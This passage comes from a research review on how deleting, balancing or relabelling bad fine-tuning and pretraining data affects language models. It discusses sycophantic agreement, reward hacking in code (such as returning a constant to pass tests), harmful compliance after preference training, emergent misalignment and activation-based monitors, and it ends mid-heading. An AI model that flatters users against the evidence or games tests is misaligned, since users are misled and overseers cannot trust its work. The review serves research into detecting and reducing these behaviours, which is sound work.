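As the data had no obvious bad examples, Blank and colleagues looked for hidden ones with the model's internal activations:

1. They ran the models from before and after preference training on the test questions and averaged the difference in their activations. This gave a direction associated with becoming more sycophantic.
2. For every training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one.
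3. They scored each pair by the cosine similarity between its difference and the sycophancy direction, which measures how closely the two point the same way.
4. They removed the highest-scoring pairs and trained again.

Removing up to 60,000 pairs, 23% of the dataset, did not meaningfully reduce sycophancy, although the same method had worked well against a different behaviour. A second method scored pairs by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure would favour the preferred answer. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised sycophancy less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs did, and removing those highest-scoring pairs had no useful effect.

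Blank and colleagues conclude that each pair contributes a little to sycophancy and that no small group is responsible. Training on random samples of the Qwen pairs supports this, since the switching rate rose steadily from 14% with 10,000 pairs to 31% with 75,000. They infer that a developer could delete over 70% of the full dataset without affecting sycophancy, but this follows only if all the remaining pairs come from the Qwen half, which had a much stronger effect than the half judged by GPT-4.1.

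They explain the effect by the difference between the two teachers. The large Qwen model switched to a wrong answer under pressure 13.6% of the time, and the small one 0.6%. With one teacher writing all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the preferences is:

reward(answer) = ln [p_preferred(answer) / p_rejected(answer)]

The two probabilities are each teacher's probability of giving the answer. If we use the switching rates as rough estimates of these, the reward for giving in to pressure is ln(13.6 / 0.6), or about 3.1. The student learns how the large model differs from the small one, and giving in to users is part of that difference, even if no training pair shows it. Blank and colleagues trained students on 15 different pairs of teachers, and this log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy.

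If this is right, choosing different teachers should work better than filtering pairs. The results for some of the other datasets suggest that it does:

| Preference data | Switches to a wrong answer | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 56.3% |
| Full dataset | 31.6% | 57.5% |
| 75,000 random Qwen pairs | 31.1% | 57.3% |
| 10,000 random Qwen pairs | 14.3% | 56.6% |
| Only pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 57.2% |
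| OLMo 2 32B preferred, OLMo 2 7B rejected | 11.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B preferred, Qwen3 32B rejected | 0.6% | 39.3% |

Removing the half of the data that came from Qwen cut the increase in sycophancy by more than half, which scoring individual pairs had failed to do. Using the two OLMo 2 models as teachers avoided the increase, because the larger of the two is less sycophantic. MMLU accuracy was as high as with the full dataset.

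The last row shows a bad way to eliminate sycophancy. When the small Qwen model's answers were the preferred ones, the student almost never gave in, but its MMLU accuracy fell by 17 points. Formatting explains part of the drop, since 21% of the student's answers contained no readable choice, but accuracy was only about 50% even among the readable ones.

These figures provide little evidence about how much filtering harms other skills. Blank and colleagues report no MMLU scores for the models trained after filtering, and the test is fairly insensitive anyway, because training on the whole preference dataset raised accuracy by only about one point. A loss in writing or following instructions could easily go unnoticed.

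The results also come from preference training, and only from student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When Blank and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, the switching rate rose to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as with DPO. They did not test filtering in that setting.

### Telling warranted agreement from sycophancy

A filter for overt sycophancy would discard far fewer useful examples if it could recognise and keep warranted agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic and warranted agreement can be distinguished using a model's activations, at least on easy questions. They used arithmetic and simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and kept only questions that the model answered reliably when no answer was suggested. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations for answers that showed it and subtracted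 the average for answers that did not. This gave them a direction for scoring new answers.

Where in the model they took the activations made a big difference. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the early ones mainly distinguished agreement from disagreement. This table shows how the method classified agreeing answers in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3:

| | Early layers | Late layers |
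|---|---|---|
| Genuine agreements mistaken for sycophancy, out of 10,000 | 5,072 | 579 |
| Sycophantic agreements recognised, out of 10,000 | 5,763 | 9,251 |

In the invented set of 1,000 examples, a filter with the late-layer rates would delete about 93 of the 100 sycophantic answers and 39 of the 680 warranted ones. A filter with the early-layer rates would delete about 58 sycophantic answers and 345 warranted ones.

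The late-layer figures are probably close to a best case. In these datasets, every sycophantic agreement is a false statement and every genuine one is true, so the method may partly be detecting falsehood. Detecting falsehood would help with arithmetic, but not with claims whose truth the model doesn't know. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tried the directions on harder questions about common misconceptions, where the behaviours remained separable but the effect was small. Subtracting the sycophancy direction lowered agreement with false claims by 4.5 points, from 49.8%, and agreement with true claims by 0.2 points.

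Other work on activations suggests that one detector may not catch every kind of sycophancy. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that an opinion the user states affects the model early and biases its search for an answer. Pushback without content, such as "Are you sure?", works through different components that suppress the original answer. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) uses activations to estimate how strongly a reasoning model leans towards a user's wrong suggestion after each sentence, and in the best case the estimates explained 74% of the variation. A developer might use similar estimates to mask the sentences where the reasoning drifts towards the suggestion and keep the rest of the example.

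#### Comparing the answer with the evidence

When the truth is uncertain, one can ask whether the model moved further towards the user than the evidence justified. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, do this with Bayes' rule. They ask the model how probable an outcome X is, how probable a piece of evidence E would be if X were true or false, and how probable X is given E. The last answer should equal:

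P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that a negotiation will end in a deal. It then receives news of a concession, to which it assigns a probability of 60% if there will be a deal and 20% if not. Its estimate should rise to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or 67%.

Atwell and colleagues then add an opinion that there will be a deal, attributed to an unnamed third party in one version and to the user in another. If the model's estimate rises from 67% to 70% when the third party holds that opinion, and to 85% when the user does, the first 3 points could be a reasonable response to somebody's opinion. The other 15 points count as sycophancy because they depend on who holds it.

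This test needs no answer key, so it can be applied to moral judgements and forecasts. But it tests whether the model is consistent with its own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. It also requires several estimates per example, so a developer couldn't apply it directly to a set of finished answers. Atwell and colleagues report that two fine-tuning methods based on the rule significantly reduced both sycophancy and inconsistency. Both methods train the model towards a better estimate, so they are closer to repair than to deletion.

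#### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to have measured how much warranted agreement a real sycophancy filter removes from a fine-tuning set. The nearest figure is 579 in 10,000, from Vennemeyer and colleagues, but it comes from answers written to a template. The counts in Blank and colleagues' four cases depend on how well their language-model judge distinguishes true views from false ones, and they give no error rate for it. Wong and colleagues measured their medical probe's false-positive rates on all honest answers, not just agreeing ones.

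A developer could get a usable estimate of how often the filter wrongly flags warranted agreement by having a person pick out a few hundred examples and counting how many the filter flags.

Testing the trained model for stubbornness is also important. Shapira and colleagues asked four recent models questions with a suggested answer, and varied the source of the suggestion. The model had previously got half of the questions wrong, and for these the suggested answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on an ordinary sycophancy test, which would not measure how often it rejected good corrections.

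Shapira and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they tried to reduce sycophancy. System prompts that warned only about the user made models less sycophantic but also less willing to believe reliable sources. The two effects had a correlation of 0.87 in the newest commercial models. In two smaller open models, the researchers identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. Performance on general tests hardly changed, but the models accepted fewer correct suggestions from experts, reference works and tools.

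This can be consistent with the finding that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate, because the two studies used different kinds of questions. Vennemeyer and colleagues used questions the model could already answer correctly, so it did not have to change its answer to agree with a correct user. Shapira and colleagues included questions where the model was wrong and the user's suggestion was right. Warranted agreement is probably most at risk in those cases, when the user has information the model lacks. Neither group filtered training data, so it is still unknown whether deleting examples has the same side effect.

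### Balancing the data

The most direct way to fix a dataset in which the user is always correct is to add users who are wrong. For the question about 192 and 160, a second example could have the user propose 16, which divides both numbers but isn't their largest common divisor. The response would show the same working but end by correcting the user. If half the users are right and half are wrong, always agreeing is correct only half the time, which is the lowest value max(q, 1 − q) can take. The model then has to do the calculation to know whether to agree. Wichers and colleagues trained a comparison model on data that included such corrections.

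Balancing is easy for arithmetic, because a program can generate the wrong proposals and check the answers. In the invented set of 1,000 examples, after the sycophantic answers are replaced, the user is right in 700 and wrong in 300, so balancing the set would take 400 more examples in which the user is wrong. Deleting 400 of the examples in which the user is right would also balance it, but would lose 400 good answers.

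Users who are right and users who are wrong should otherwise sound alike in the training data. If the users who are wrong always sound hesitant, the model can learn to correct hesitant users without checking what they say. Another experiment by Wichers and colleagues shows how readily models use cues like this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience was positive and every other review was neutral or negative. When they reversed this pattern in the test reviews, the model was less accurate than a model trained on data without the pattern.

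An even split between true and false claims makes sense for claims the model can check, and realistic proportions make sense for the rest. When a model can't check a claim, such as a user's account of their own symptoms, it has to rely on how often users are right about that kind of thing. Training on accounts that are false half the time would make it too suspicious.

The set should also include challenges to both correct and wrong answers. The model should keep a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" and change a wrong one when given a good correction. The test used by Blank and colleagues starts only from correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Scoring both cases would show whether training had made the model more discerning or just more stubborn.

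Balancing the examples also has limits. The preference data for OLMo 3 favoured agreement with true views and disagreement with false ones, and it contained more clear cases of users being wrong than right. Sycophancy still more than doubled. Only about 5,200 of the 260,000 pairs were clear cases, so a larger number might have had more effect. But if the trait comes from the difference between two teachers, changing the teachers is probably easier, as was done with the OLMo 2 pair without a measurable loss of MMLU accuracy.

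## Weaker recognition of the removed behaviour

Deleting bad examples could also make a model worse at recognising the behaviour they showed. This matters to a developer who plans to use the model to review code, grade answers or check its own work. There is less evidence for this loss than for the others, because most experiments measure how a model behaves and not what it can recognise.

### Three abilities

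The function described earlier cheats by returning 11 for every input instead of the n-th prime. A model could recognise this cheat when it reviews another programmer's code, or notice it in code that it is writing itself. It could also know that the user doesn't want code like this, even if the code passes the test. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, for instance if it criticises the cheat in a review but writes it when its own solution fails.

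A deleted example contributes no gradient during fine-tuning. The model is therefore not trained to predict gamed code, which might have taught it what such code looks like, and it gets no signal that the code is wrong. Screening during reinforcement learning has the same limitation, since dropping a gamed answer leaves the model about as likely to produce it as before.

However, keeping the example as an ordinary demonstration wouldn't teach the model that the code is wrong either, because supervised fine-tuning treats every answer as correct. Deletion mainly gives up the chance to use the example in some other way, and each ability calls for a different use:

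- To spot a flaw in other people's work, a model has to tell a flawed answer from a similar sound one. Labelled pairs of the two train it on the difference.
- To notice a flaw in its own output, a model has to interrupt an answer that is going wrong. Examples with a mistake followed by a correction show how to do this, and polished answers don't.
- To know that a behaviour is unwanted, a model needs some sign of disapproval, such as a refusal, a criticism or a preference for another answer.

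### Deleting preferences or reversing them

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri compare deleting bad examples with turning them into corrections. They studied the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose preference data consists of 378,341 pairs. For each prompt, GPT-4o graded answers from a pool of 20 models. Each pair used the best answer as the preferred one and a random choice from the rest as the rejected one.

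After training on these pairs, OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts like this, 7.6% of its answers were harmful. The rate had been close to zero before preference training, and it stayed low afterwards for requests without the extra instruction.

Xiao and Aranguri ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's two answers matched a direction in the model's activations, much as Blank and colleagues did for sycophancy. They built the direction from 150 prompts that produced harmful answers only after preference training and only with the extra instruction. For each prompt, they ran a harmful and a harmless answer through the model as it was before preference training, then averaged the differences in activations across prompts. They also used this earlier model to score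 the training pairs.

Blank and colleagues had little success with their ranking, but here the top-ranked pairs had a visible fault. They were typically harmful requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Deleting such a pair removes a bad lesson but also discards a refusal. Swapping the two answers makes the refusal the preferred one. The table shows the rate of harmful answers after retraining with each change:

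| Pairs changed | Top-ranked, deleted | Top-ranked, swapped | Random, deleted | Random, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| 12,000 | 3.3% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| 30,000 | 2.9% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% |

Deleting the 30,000 top-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping them reduced harmful answers by 78%. With 3,000 or 12,000 pairs, deletion worked better. This is odd, because a swapped pair should push the model away from complying, while a deleted pair has no effect. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that swapping needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise. The pattern also depends on how the pairs are ranked. Swapping was already slightly better at 12,000 pairs when they were ranked by gradients, but it was never better when a language-model judge ranked them.

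The advantage of swapping at 30,000 pairs may be due to chance. Deleting random pairs gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2% with no clear pattern, so random differences between training runs could be as large as the 1.2 points between deletion and swapping. The published confidence intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, not for differences between runs.

Swapping 30,000 random pairs also cut harmful answers by about a third. Most of those pairs presumably had nothing to do with harmful requests, so swapping may work partly by undoing some of the preference training. Consistent with this, two other scores moved part of the way back to their values before preference training. Whichever method chose the 30,000 pairs, swapping them lowered accuracy on the GSM8K maths test from 72.5% to 68–69% (53.8% before preference training) and raised refusals of safe requests from 6.8% to 9–11% (14.4%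 before). Deletion left the maths score essentially unchanged.

The discarded pairs probably contain some useful correction, but deleting more data worked at least as well as keeping it. Xiao and Aranguri also removed every pair with an answer from any of four source models that were over-represented among the top-ranked pairs. When they used a variant of the ranking that compares each pair with the 150 prompts separately, harmful answers fell to 1.2%, and the maths score was 74.2%. This removed at least 92,000 pairs, about a quarter of the data.

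These results don't directly measure recognition, because nobody asked OLMo 2 to judge whether an answer was harmful. A model can score well on this test by refusing more often, without getting better at judging answers. But the method suggests that the model could distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones before it trained on any of the pairs, since the direction came from the model at that stage. When Xiao and Aranguri added the direction to that earlier model's activations, the share of harmful answers to requests with an extra instruction rose from 0% to 29%.

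### Vulnerable code and its repaired version

Security research tests recognition more directly. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters to decide whether a C or C++ function is vulnerable.

They built two datasets that share 24,747 vulnerable functions. One adds 19,418 patched versions of those functions, with changes ranging from a single line to a substantial rewrite. The other adds 19,418 unrelated functions with no known flaw. The table shows the range across the five models when the models gave only a verdict. The last column is the share of vulnerable functions correctly flagged minus the share of safe functions wrongly flagged, averaged over the models. Guessing would score 0 and a perfect detector would score 100.

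| Safe code in training | Safe code in test | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 80–85% | 22–30% | 59 |
| Unrelated | Patched | 97–98% | 94–95% | 3 |
| Patched | Patched | 57–78% | 46–68% | 9 |
| Patched | Unrelated | 60–82% | 63–83% | Below 1 |

The models trained with unrelated code seemed competent until they were tested on patched code, almost all of which they flagged as flawed. They had probably learned which kinds of function tend to have a flaw, but not how to tell whether the flaw is present.

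Training on patched versions of vulnerable functions made the models only slightly better at telling the two apart, and it left them unable to tell vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones. A developer who wants a model to review code should therefore probably train it on labelled vulnerable functions and both kinds of safe code. *PatchCon* (2026) trains a detector in roughly this way and gives the patched versions more weight than other safe functions.

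The 94–95% figure may be too high. The same models flagged 80–85% of the vulnerable functions in one test and 97–98% in the other, although both tests draw on the same pool. One possible reason is that the patched test contains functions from the other dataset's training portion. Huang and colleagues describe separating training and test data within each dataset, but not across the two. The labels are also unreliable, since the evidence they cite indicates only that more than 50% of the source datasets' labels are correct.

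Adding written explanations to the training data made the models less likely to flag code as vulnerable. GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations with access to the correct label and a description of the flaw. When the Llama model was trained on these explanations with unrelated safe code, it flagged 65% of patched functions instead of 94%, but its detection of vulnerable ones also fell, from 97% to 69%.

All of these models trained on vulnerable functions, so the experiment can't show how much worse a model would recognise them if they were filtered out. It does show that a model can train on labelled flaws and still recognise them poorly. *To Err is Machine* (2024) also reports that more training data and fine-tuning made little difference to vulnerability detection.

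### Labelled cheats and failed attempts

Labelled examples have worked much better against a cruder trick. Some language-model judges accept an answer that consists only of an opening line promising a solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes adding 20,000 such empty answers, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary judging examples. The resulting judges almost never accepted the tested versions of the trick on any of five benchmarks. Such a specific improvement is unlikely to come just from having 12.5% more training data.

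Agents that carry out tasks on a computer produce long records of commands and results, and developers often train only on the records of successful attempts. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) warns that this can remove the steps from which a model would learn to diagnose a problem and recover from it.

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), researchers trained two Qwen3 models on successful or failed records from DeepSeek-V3.2:

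| Training records | Tasks completed, 8-billion-parameter model | Tasks completed, 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 8,100 successful | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| 2,500 failed | 3.5% | 16.1% |

The larger model scored slightly higher after training on these failures than after training on 8,100 successful records from Claude Opus 4.6 (15.4%). But the two sets differ in size, so it is unclear how much the failures themselves limited the models' performance. The models also appear to have imitated the failures as ordinary demonstrations, and the test counted completed tasks rather than recognised mistakes.

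Marking a whole record as bad can do more harm than deleting it. In *Terminal-World* (2026), penalising failed records gave worse results than leaving them out. Four language-model judges reviewed 300 of these supposed failures, and a majority considered the task complete in 68% of cases. The penalty therefore fell on many correct steps. A label that identified the step that went wrong would be more useful.

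*AgentHER* (Liang Ding, 2026) instead gives each failed record a new goal that the agent did achieve. Processing 3,000 records cost $2.98, and human raters judged 97.1% of the new labels correct on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. Models can then learn how to complete tasks from records that a filter would discard. However, because the new goal turns the failure into a success, a model can no longer learn from the record how to recognise the failure.

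### Noticing a mistake in one's own answer

A model that can find a mistake in someone else's text may still miss the same mistake in its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1. The model corrects the wrong answer, 3, when it appears in the user's message, but stops without correcting it when it appears in the model's own answer.

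Tsui measured how much accuracy the model loses when the error is its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 open models not specially trained for long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. These models were capable of correcting many of the errors but didn't do so in their own text.

Tsui attributes this to clean training data. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in several fine-tuning sets. The median answer contained none in the ordinary sets, but 30 and 170 in two large sets written by reasoning models.

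He then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples, many of which included corrections. Its blind spot fell from 83% to 9% on trivial questions, from 97% to 35% on school maths, and from 89% to 21% on harder maths. Over 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of checking its work.

A filter that removes any answer with a bad step would also delete answers that make a mistake and then correct it. But keeping them is risky when the bad step shows an unwanted trait. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment with faulty tests, training on honest solutions, some of which discussed cheating, made the model game the tests more often. Masking the mistake and training only on the correction could reduce this risk.

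The blind spot may matter less in practice than one would expect from the 64.5% figure, which Tsui measured using errors he had inserted himself. When he used mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them, even in a user's message. The errors were also in maths, logic and facts, so the results might not hold for sycophancy or gamed code. Adding "Wait" after an inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so polished data had apparently left the models' ability to correct themselves intact but unused.

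### What the model already knows

Deleting fine-tuning examples probably does little to weaken a model's recognition of the removed behaviour. The model was already trained on plenty of insecure code and flattery during pretraining, and deleting a few thousand later examples doesn't remove what it learned there. Filtering pretraining text is more drastic, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) cites evidence that it can reduce a model's ability to identify toxicity.

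Keeping bad examples can also change how a model behaves without erasing its knowledge that the behaviour is bad. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code or wrong answers to trivia questions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original models rated themselves.

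Training on bad data may also damage a related kind of recognition. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), after fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment, models could no longer tell their own text from other models' text better than chance. Recognising one's own writing is different from recognising a bad habit in it, but the result is a reason not to assume that unfiltered data protects self-knowledge.

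The argument from pretraining is weaker for subtle flaws. Before Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, it flagged 28% of vulnerable functions and 25% of patched ones as vulnerable, even when it reasoned before answering. Pretraining had evidently given it little ability to tell them apart. But a few thousand unlabelled insecure demonstrations probably wouldn't have taught it to do so either, so deleting them may still lose very little.

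Filtering could even help one kind of detector. *ANVIL* (2024) hides a line of code, has a language model fill it in, and compares the result with the original. Because most training code is sound, a vulnerable line is more likely to differ from the model's prediction. Fine-tuning a model only on secure code might widen that difference, although *ANVIL* did not test this.

A developer can also save the filtered-out examples and train a separate detector on them. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses a simple classifier to distinguish the activations of models trained to game tasks from those of control models. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains an auditor on the outputs of a model that looks for exploits. It warns that some high-scoring outputs are genuine, so labelling them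 all as exploits would add errors. A separate detector is probably enough for reviewing finished answers, but it doesn't teach the original model to correct itself while writing.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to compare recognition before and after a trait filter while keeping the training set the same size. Suppose a developer has 4,000 honest coding solutions and 1,000 gamed ones. A suitable experiment would fine-tune copies of one model on four sets of 5,000 examples, each with the 4,000 honest solutions and a different final thousand:

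| Training set | The other 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | The gamed solutions, as ordinary demonstrations |
| Filtered | New honest solutions |
| Labelled | Reviews, half of gamed solutions and half of honest ones |
| Review control | Reviews, half of code with ordinary bugs and half of honest code |

The review control is necessary because practice in reviewing any code might improve the detection of gaming.

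The experimenters could test recognition in other people's work by showing every model the same matched pairs of gamed and honest solutions. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) provides a collection covering 54 kinds of gaming. The experimenters should report false alarms as well as detections, since a model that flags every solution would otherwise get a perfect score. They could test self-correction by placing a gamed step either in the model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message, as Tsui did. To test whether the model has learned that gaming is unwanted, they could ask it which of two solutions a user would prefer, without mentioning cheating.

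The original model should take the same tests. If it scores about the same as both the filtered and unfiltered models, deletion has not measurably damaged recognition. If only the model trained on labelled gamed solutions improves, the developer has missed a chance to teach recognition, but filtering has not removed an ability the model already had. A filtered model that scores below both the original and the unfiltered model would be the clearest evidence of harm.

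## What removing toxic text from pretraining data costs, and how far the comparison holds

Researchers have run something close to the missing experiment for pretraining. They trained models from scratch on web text with and without its most toxic part, then tested the models' abilities, including how well they recognised toxic text. In several of these studies, they scored documents with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that people had rated for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity groups. It scores each document from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be toxic.

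### General ability after a toxicity filter

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, made the measurement that later work builds on. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to compare ways of choosing the data. In the toxicity experiments, they removed every document that scored above a threshold from C4, a large collection of English web pages. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents instead. They fine-tuned each model before testing it, and compared the results with those of a model pretrained on all of C4:

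| Toxicity filter | Data kept | Question answering | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 removed | 98% | +0.2% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Above 0.9 removed | 95% | −0.7% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 removed | 86% | −1.2% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 removed | 76% | −2.0% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 removed | 61% | −2.7% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Below 0.06 removed (inverse) | 92% | +1.7% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

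The strictest filter halved toxic output and lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%. The loss was largest for questions based on web pages (4.4%) and Wikipedia (3.8%), and smallest for academic ones (0.3%). Pretraining is expensive, so Longpre and colleagues could not repeat their runs, and changes of 1% or less may well be due to chance.

#### Less text or different text

Longpre and colleagues caution that question answering may have suffered simply because the filtered models had less training data, but their own results suggest otherwise. They also filtered C4 for quality, using a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The strictest quality filter kept only 46% of the data, yet question answering improved by 0.7%.

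The contrast is clearer between sets of similar size. The toxicity filter that kept 76% of the data lowered question answering by 2.0%. A quality filter that kept 73% raised it by 1.2%, and an inverse quality filter, which also kept 73% but removed the best-scoring text, lowered it by 3.1%. Shorter training doesn't seem to explain the drops either, since the paper lists 88,064 updates for all models of this size. The filtered models apparently trained for just as long on less varied text.

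The amount of data may still matter. Models could probably learn little from the text that the quality filter removed, and the benefit of removing it could have hidden the harm from having less text overall. In the notation used for fine-tuning, Longpre and colleagues compared U with F and had no random subset R. Training a model on a random 61% of C4 would show how much of the 2.7% comes from having less data.

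In another experiment, they left out one kind of source at a time from the Pile, a collection of 22 sources. The effect depended heavily on which text they removed. Removing code and maths, 19% of the text, lowered question-answering performance by only 0.1%, while removing books, just 7% of the text, lowered it by 2.7%, the same loss as under the strictest toxicity filter on C4.

Books in the Pile scored highly for quality but were also among its most toxic sources, because they contain strong language and sex. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as average and scored better for quality than documents with low toxicity scores. A toxicity filter therefore probably deletes a lot of long, well-written text along with the abuse. That seems to explain the loss better than the amount of data alone.

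### Recognising toxic text

To test how well the models recognised toxic text, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned them on labelled toxic and harmless examples for 10,000 updates. Models that had seen less toxic text in pretraining were still worse at telling the two apart, mostly on DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples. The strictest filter lowered the AUC from 84.2% to 75.6% on DynaHate's latest round, but only from 91.1% to 90.2% on Toxigen, a collection of subtle statements about minorities.

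Of all the toxicity filters, the inverse filter produced the model that was best at recognising toxic text, and Longpre and colleagues recommend it to developers who want a model for that task. But its advantage is small. They report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. On that test, the inverse filter's gain is 2.0 points over one baseline and 0.1 over the other. The strictest quality filter, which was not designed to help with toxicity, did about as well.

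The harm from strict toxicity filtering is better established. The 8.6-point fall on DynaHate is far larger than the difference between the baselines, and recognition also fell by 2.7% under the strictest filter on the Pile. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found a modest loss with a different test. The researchers trained a simple toxicity classifier on the internal activations of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The classifier's F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 when they pretrained the model on the least toxic 22% of C4's documents.

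### Adding toxic text back

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tests the effect of adding toxic text to pretraining data instead of removing it. Kenneth Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text, taken from C4, fixed and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the training data, in steps of five points. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, losing it could not explain any harm. They pretrained OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, twice at each level.

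General ability hardly changed. The average on eight standard tests stayed at 51–52%, and accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, was 31.2% without 4chan and 32.8% at the 20% level. Longpre and colleagues found a larger effect when they removed toxic documents from C4, perhaps because those documents also contained good writing and useful facts, both of which are presumably less common in forum posts.

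Li and colleagues then looked for toxicity in the model's activations by training a separate probe on each of its 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They used 8,960 statements that people had rated. The probes were on average about 0.9 points more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the one trained with none (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). This difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate.

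These heads are useful for steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity while it writes. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths. The table gives the toxicity of the resulting text on two sets of prompts (from 0 to 100), and the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages its language ability:

| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
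|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, at almost the same loss. Results under strong steering overstate the benefit of training on 4chan, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model much more than the clean one. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model did similar damage, so comparing those is fairer. In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on Toxigen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

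When 4chan made up more than 10% of the pretraining data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean model. The benefit also depended on the later training method. Adding 10% 4chan lowered the Toxigen score only from 39.3 to 37.6 after supervised fine-tuning, but from 38.9 to 27.5 after DPO.

#### Entanglement

Li and colleagues think that toxic text helps because a model represents a rare concept less distinctly. A network has more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some of the directions that represent them must overlap, and changing one concept also changes others. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

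entanglement(i) = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j other than i

Here each v is a direction of length 1. Two perpendicular directions have an overlap of 0, and two at 60 degrees have an overlap of 0.5. If the directions for toxicity and anatomy are at 60 degrees, steering the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it half a unit away from anatomy, so it may write worse medical answers.

Li and colleagues measured entanglement in a toy model with four dimensions and twelve features, each a short repeating sequence from one of three sources. With twelve directions in four dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √[(12 − 4) / (11 × 4)], or about 0.43. Well-represented features had an average entanglement of around 0.8. Features from an underrepresented source were more entangled, and their entanglement fell towards that average as the model saw more examples of them.

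The only evidence for OLMo-1B is that the probes became more accurate. Less entanglement could explain this, but the model could also be representing toxicity more strongly without separating it any better from other concepts.

The result may not hold for much larger models trained on more varied data. OLMo-1B was trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, and 4chan is an extreme source, almost entirely toxic and written in the style of one forum. Ordinary websites often mix toxic sentences with useful ones. Li and colleagues call 25% exaggerated and say developers should find the right proportion by experiment.

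### Text by and about minorities

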